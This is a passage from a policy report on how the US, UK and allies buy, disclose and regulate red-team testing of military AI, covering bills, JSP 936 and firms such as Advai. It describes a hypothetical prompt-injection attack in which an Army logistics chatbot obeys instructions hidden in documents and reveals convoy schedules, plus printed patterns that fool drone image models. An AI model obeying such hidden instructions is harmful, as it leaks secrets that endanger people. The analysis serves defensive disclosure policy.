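*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer channel. Trump's June executive order told the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14. The order's clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The phrase "AI cybersecurity" is misleading here, because Gold Eagle is meant for flaws that AI discovers, whereas the Army's red team has found a flaw in an AI model. Participation is voluntary, which Senator Mark Warner criticized as too weak.

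The government can also keep a flaw secret through its vulnerabilities equities process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell the product's maker or save the flaw for spying and other operations. If a foreign military used the same public model as the Army, an intelligence agency might want to keep the attack for itself, while the Army would want the model fixed because its own convoy depends on it. It is unconfirmed whether the process has ever considered a flaw in an AI model, or whether a contractor's finding would reach it.

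### Flaws that nobody can patch

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, argue that AI needs a different approach because many of its best-known weaknesses have no known fix.

Cybersecurity already has a few problems like this. Spectre is a class of processor flaws that engineers consider unpatchable in general, and the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. Defenders patch individual attacks where they can, make other attacks harder, and add layers of protection.

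In the convoy case, the developer might train the model to ignore the red team's exact instruction. If the red team then rewords the instruction in 100 ways and 30 of them still work, the training hasn't removed the weakness. Publishing the attack would help adversaries, but withholding it would leave other users unaware that they shouldn't give the model access to secrets.

The Army could stop the chatbot from opening convoy schedules for users who aren't authorized to see them, without waiting for a better model. Other users need to know about this precaution more than they need the exact prompts, so the Army could warn them about the type of attack and give the prompts only to developers and trusted testers.

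Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each place where it appears as a separate vulnerability. Cybersecurity already has separate catalogues for types of weakness and for individual flaws. Here, the class would be "the model obeys instructions hidden in documents", and its entry might stay open for years. The entry for the Army's chatbot could close once the office fixed the permissions and another test confirmed the fix.

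They also recommend planning for longer disclosure timelines and more parties, especially with open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

Extending the disclosure period from 90 to 180 days helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and it gives an attacker three more months in which other users don't know about the danger. If the developer has no realistic prospect of a fix, the deadline should apply to warnings and precautions instead. The argument for a longer period also doesn't cover every AI flaw, since OpenAI did patch the attack on its training data. The red team needs to find out whether the flaw can be fixed before anyone agrees to a long delay.

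The case for government secrecy also changes when a flaw can't be patched. Telling the maker about an ordinary flaw usually leads to a fix, which ends the flaw's value to spies. Telling people about an unpatchable flaw may leave much of that value intact while letting American users protect themselves, though a public warning would also let foreign users take the same precautions. Secrecy makes little sense for a type of attack as well known as hidden instructions, but the case for it is stronger when someone finds an unusual version that works nearly every time.

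### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report flaws like this. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill is not law, and no later action on it is confirmed.

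The bill attracted more attention in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to:

- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material
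- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the department is still accurate and complete

The seven-day limit could allow a much longer delay. Suppose the red team finds the convoy attack on day 0 and the Army lets it tell the developer on day 10. If the developer takes until day 24 to conclude that the flaw is material, its report isn't due until day 31. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations, which could limit how long a company may take to decide whether a flaw is material.

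The bill would probably miss most specialist testing firms. According to The Vanguard USA, it covers a company only if the company has, or is seeking, defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years, counting affiliates, or use a model from a company that did. HiddenLayer's two known Air Force contracts add up to about $3 million. Its place on SHIELD would bring it closer to $100 million only if the regulations counted SHIELD's ceiling, which HiddenLayer shares with the holders of more than 2,000 other awards.

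Scale AI is much more likely to qualify. Its CDAO agreement has a $500 million ceiling, and its Thunderforge project uses Microsoft's models. But it is unclear whether Scale would have to report flaws it found in another company's model, or only flaws in the systems it supplies.

A small red team's finding could still reach the Pentagon through the developer, if someone tells the developer and the developer is a covered contractor. The reports would go to the Pentagon, but the bill isn't known to require a warning to allies or commercial users.

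### Other proposals in Congress

Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has a similar gap. It counts the discovery of a material vulnerability as an incident, and its definition of a covered contract includes evaluation, but it defines a covered contractor as one that "develops or provides" a frontier model, which leaves out a company that only tests one. Congress would also get a summary of the testing before the department first deployed a category of high-consequence AI. Mission-critical logistics could be one such category, so lawmakers might hear about tests of systems like the Army's chatbot.

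Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's proposed *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* fits the red team's finding better. It would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise from testing. An official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the official would require a written plan and confirmation that any protective measures were in place before the system could stay in use. A change to the chatbot's permissions could satisfy this requirement even if nobody could fix the model.

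The programme would accept good-faith reports from contractors and from subcontractors "at any tier", and would bar the department from punishing them for reporting. That protection wouldn't stop a developer from suing a vendor for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and the section doesn't require anyone to tell the developer about a report. The committee approved the bill on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, but it is not yet known whether the programme will survive negotiations with the Senate.

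The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Jackson of Texas, would require less of companies. It calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats and sets no minimum contract size. It covers contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department, so a company that only attacks models might not be covered. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted the amendment.

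| Proposal | Main effect | Would it reach an AI testing firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Gillibrand bill | Reports within 72 hours or seven days | Probably only a very large one, such as Scale AI |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Treats material vulnerabilities as incidents | Only if it also supplies a frontier model |
| House section 1501 | Department-wide reporting programme | Yes, including subcontractors |
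| Jackson amendment | Voluntary guidance | Probably not, if it only tests |

An individual tester who reported that a company was hiding a flaw would need protection from retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in autumn 2026, would give it to employees and independent contractors of AI companies. But according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill defines a security vulnerability mainly as a lapse that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it. An attack that reveals a convoy's route doesn't necessarily expose the AI technology itself, so the tester might instead have to show that the company had broken a federal law or failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

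## Purchases by the United Kingdom and other allies

The United Kingdom has published few records of buying AI tests for its armed forces, and most of the confirmed work has gone to one small British company, Advai. The records don't include measured results, such as attack success rates, or the prices of individual tests.

### Advai's work for the Ministry of Defence

Advai has worked on military AI since 2020, when it won funding from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new ideas for the Ministry of Defence. Advai's first projects developed ways to attack and defend image models and language software, according to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*.

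Advai then worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, on printed patterns that mislead image models. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, said such a pattern might make a drone mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle. By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of the work. It could design patterns with or without access to a model's internals and make them resemble existing patterns so they stood out less.

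This resembles the physical attacks in DARPA's SABER programme more than the prompt attacks that most commercial vendors sell. But DASA doesn't say how often the patterns worked, at what distance or against which models, and its account partly advertises its own funding.

Advai later helped the Royal Navy compare AI models from several suppliers. The Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems, was the third partner. The ministry called these its first independent tests of this kind, but it hasn't said what the models did or which performed best.

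In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded £17.5 million of work in five lots to support its Defence AI Centre. Advai won the data science lot and the consulting firm Deloitte won the AI assurance lot, according to the ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). "Assurance" is the usual British term for gathering evidence that a system can be trusted, and it covers paperwork and legal review as well as test attacks on the system.

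Deloitte may not be attacking any models. In a July notice, apparently for the same work, the Defence AI Centre (2025) asked for leadership and "client-side support", and said the assurance programme would centralize existing activities across defence. The December notice lists price as the only award criterion, which would be a poor way to choose a skilled tester. But one of the notice's reference numbers is an obvious placeholder, so that entry may also be a mistake.

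| Project | Customer | Date | Value | What the supplier tested, and how | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advai's attack research | DASA and Dstl | From 2020 | Unpublished | Image and language models, with attacks that include printed patterns | No measurements |
| Advai's side-by-side tests | Royal Navy | Before November 2025 | Unpublished | Models from several suppliers, purpose unknown | None |
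| AI Model Arena, built with Advai | Defence AI Centre | Announced November 2025 | Unpublished | Suppliers' models, scored on one platform | None |
| Advai's data science support | Defence AI Centre | December 2025 | Part of £17.5 million | No test described | None |
| Deloitte's assurance support | Defence AI Centre | December 2025 | Part of £17.5 million | No test described | None |

### The AI Model Arena

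The AI Model Arena is the closest British equivalent to MYSTIC DEPOT, the shared test system that US agencies asked companies to propose in 2026. Suppliers enter their models, and the platform scores them against defence requirements for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It can assess up to 100 models at once, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. Suppliers get feedback, and the most promising models go forward to procurement teams. The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund is also a partner.

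The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It was still a pilot when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) that it be made permanent.

The Arena is only an initial screening, and the ministry plans fuller tests before deployment. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI built into a larger platform is hard to test in a competition of this kind.

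Choosing the best of many models also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. Suppose 100 models are all 80% accurate and each is tested on 400 questions. Chance alone would typically move a score by about two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the top model would score about 85% on average, even though it is no better than the others. The ministry could correct for this by retesting the finalists on new questions, which would also help if suppliers had used the feedback to tune their models to the first test.

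Advai's roles could eventually conflict. Its data science lot serves all of the Defence AI Centre's programmes, so Advai staff might help adapt a model that later enters the Arena. DASA also credits Advai with a system that retrains models in the field, although the company's slogan is "We don't make AI - we break it". There is no evidence that Advai has scored its own work. The ministry could prevent such a conflict by keeping Advai's data science staff away from any model that will compete.

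### Mindgard, Faculty and larger contractors

Mindgard is the British company most like HiddenLayer, but it has no confirmed contract with the Ministry of Defence. It came out of Lancaster University in 2022 and sells automated red-teaming. It raised $30 million in August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Mindgard Raises $30 Million to Protect AI Systems*. IT Brief UK lists finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming and healthcare among the sectors where customers are adopting its product faster, but does not mention defence.

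Faculty, a London AI company founded in 2014, counts the ministry among its customers, according to The Stack (2026). Its defence work includes electronic warfare and decision-making, and it has partnered with the large defence contractor Leonardo, according to Resilience Media. It also advises OpenAI and other frontier developers on AI safety, as reported in Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026).

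Faculty therefore both builds and assures AI, but it isn't known to have done both for the same military system. No public contract shows it testing a model for the ministry. A conflict of interest could still arise if the ministry asked Faculty to assess a product based on an OpenAI model, because Faculty would be judging another customer's work.

Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 and has since completed the deal. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose terms, but BusinessCloud (2026) put the price at more than $1 billion. Accenture also works for Anthropic, so it now has commercial ties to two rival developers whose models a British office might want to compare.

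QinetiQ has the biggest testing role among the larger contractors. Karner and colleagues report that it tests and evaluates military equipment at 16 ministry sites, and that this work led to Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teamed with an autonomous one. The sites could be very useful for testing perception models in realistic conditions. The demonstration showed that the two aircraft could work together, but it was not a test in which a red team tried to make the AI fail.

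The clearest British contract notice for AI red-teaming is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, dated April 2024. The department is a civilian ministry, and the notice has no known link to the armed forces.

### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to most AI that the ministry develops or buys, including language models and logistics planning tools, but not to low-risk office software. A British version of the Army's logistics chatbot would almost certainly need to comply.

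JSP 936 divides responsibility for assurance among several people:

- The supplier has to show that it is competent and provide evidence about its product.
- The risk owner, an official responsible for the system's risks, judges whether the evidence is good enough.
- A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of the ministry makes sure that assurance takes place.
- The board of each major part sends a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

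Systems with higher ethical risks need approval from more senior people. Critical cases go to that same civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

The published policy calls for a "separate verification team" to check the model with data kept apart from the training and test data. It doesn't require this team or any other tester to come from outside the supplier, so a supplier could use its own staff.

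The policy also distinguishes between "must", which is compulsory, and "should", which is recommended. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an independent ethics assurance mechanism. Projects "must" bring in outside help if the ministry's staff lack the skills. That help is meant to supervise and train the staff, and the policy doesn't specifically mention testing.

Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI the ministry buys has to meet the same standard as AI it builds itself (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). This can be difficult when a supplier won't reveal how it trained a model. JSP 936 says project teams may have to set up extra assurance of their own in such cases.

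The US manual on operational tests of AI is stricter about independence than the British JSP 936, because it keeps one set of test data from the developer. JSP 936 allows the supplier to do more of the testing, but it applies to the chatbot because it covers generative AI, which the 2024 version of the US manual leaves out.

Other British rules add some independent scrutiny. The Ministry of Defence's safety policy *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026) says assurance should provide "independent, objective assessment" of how an organization manages risk. It covers safety management in general, so a project could satisfy it without testing an AI model by attacking it. For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) warns that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify.

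JSP 936 describes itself as an "aiming point", and a project that can't comply yet may plan a route to compliance. Its second part, which contains guidance on assessing ethical risks, isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced with Dstl. That part might recommend outside testing. The ministry was due to review the policy by November 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the review has changed anything.

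### What the supplier, the ministry and Dstl each do

| Organization | Main role | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Builds the system, tests it and provides evidence | Has a financial interest in a good result |
| Project team and risk owner | Decide whether the evidence is enough | Often lack AI specialists |
| Defence AI Centre | Gives technical guidance and runs the Arena | Relies on companies for some of the work |
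| Dstl | Researches attacks, defences and methods of assurance | No known duty to test every system |
| Outside tester | Does whatever its contract covers | The project has to choose to hire one |

Dstl is the ministry's best source of independent expertise. It leads the Defence AI Centre's experimentation hub, which commissions research on finding vulnerabilities in AI, according to Stotles' *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI Systems*. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* advises that people who find no negative evidence about a system "probably haven't looked hard enough". This is a good rule for any buyer who receives a red-teaming report that lists no faults.

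But research expertise doesn't give Dstl the staff to test everything the ministry buys. CSIS proposes that Dstl provide secure test facilities for the Arena and help design its attacks, which would make better use of Dstl's knowledge. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI, so any test Dstl designs for those purchases has to be quick.

### How much the ministry relies on outside testers

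Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. Several interviewees said outside assurance was "critical" because defence lacked the skills and resources to do it all itself. Some of the companies sell assurance and would benefit from more outside work, but officials also described the ministry's own capability as "nascent" and "not mature".

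The contract records support part of this claim. Advai helped build the Arena and QinetiQ runs the test sites, so the ministry relies on companies for some specialized work, but the records don't show that companies test most of its AI. The ministry has more than 400 AI initiatives under way, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the technology trade association techUK. If the five lots had equal shares of the £17.5 million, Deloitte's would be worth £3.5 million, or £8,750 for each of 400 initiatives. That would pay for very little expert red-teaming, even if Deloitte spent all of it on attacks.

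The gap may exist because the ministry does more testing itself than the interviews suggest, because some contracts are secret, or because suppliers pay for tests that never appear in public notices. Another possible reason is that many systems get little adversarial testing. The public records don't show which explanation matters most.

If Advai were sold or closed, the ministry would still have Dstl, the Defence AI Centre and an in-house unit that runs trials in realistic conditions. It might also get help from the intelligence agencies, which built their own assurance teams when few companies offered the service. One of them, GCHQ, has released Bailo, a free tool for storing models and reviewing the documents that describe them. Bailo would help the ministry keep records, but it doesn't test models by attacking them.

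Whether the Arena could keep running without Advai depends on terms that aren't public. The ministry would need the software, the test data, the right to change both, and staff who understood them. JSP 936 recommends that contracts settle who owns data, models and tests. But according to CSIS, the ministry's standard contract terms weren't designed for training data or model weights, so the Arena would have needed specially negotiated terms. A small company might resist giving up its software, which could be most of what it has to sell.

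### Foreign owners, secret data and American tools

Faculty's sale to Accenture put an important British AI company under foreign ownership. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, and its largest market is the United States. According to CSIS, the British government told departments in March 2026 to give priority to UK suppliers of AI. It is unconfirmed whether a British subsidiary of a foreign company qualifies.

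The main risk of foreign ownership is that the owner drops a product, moves the experts to other work or has to follow another country's laws, though a British owner could also do the first two. Foreign ownership doesn't make a test less accurate. A company's nationality can also be hard to define. Mindgard, for example, has headquarters in both London and Boston.

Replacing a supplier can be difficult whoever owns it. The Ministry of Defence gave Accenture one contract without a competition because another supplier's services would have been incompatible with existing work and caused "disproportionate technical difficulties". The contract isn't known to involve AI testing, but a testing company would be similarly hard to replace if nobody else could use its software and records.

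Secrecy further limits the choice of firms. A company that handles classified material at its own site may need approval as a "List X" contractor, and its staff may need clearances. Karner and colleagues found that outside testers often lack access to training data and details of how the military will use a system. CSIS also recommends giving the Arena secure facilities for classified tests, which suggests that the pilot has limited ability to run them.

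British testers may also depend on American software. A tester can keep a copy of a free tool such as Garak or PyRIT, so a change in American policy wouldn't immediately stop the work. Relying on an online American model to write the attacks or judge the replies is riskier. For example, a British team that used Claude Fable 5 as a judge would have lost access when the US government banned foreign users in June 2026. The tools and models that the ministry's testers use are unconfirmed.

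### Other allies

Dstl and the Defence AI Centre hired an adviser for £180,000 to help develop an "AI Passport" for the UK and its partners in AUKUS, a security pact with Australia and the United States, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The contract ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Stotles' *AI Passport* describes the passport as a set of common standards for adding AI to military equipment.

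Common standards could eventually let one ally reuse another's test results, which the US military services don't yet do even among themselves. But the contract was for advice, and no country is known to have tested a model under it. It is unconfirmed whether Australia, Canada, France, Germany or Israel has hired a commercial firm to red-team AI for its armed forces.
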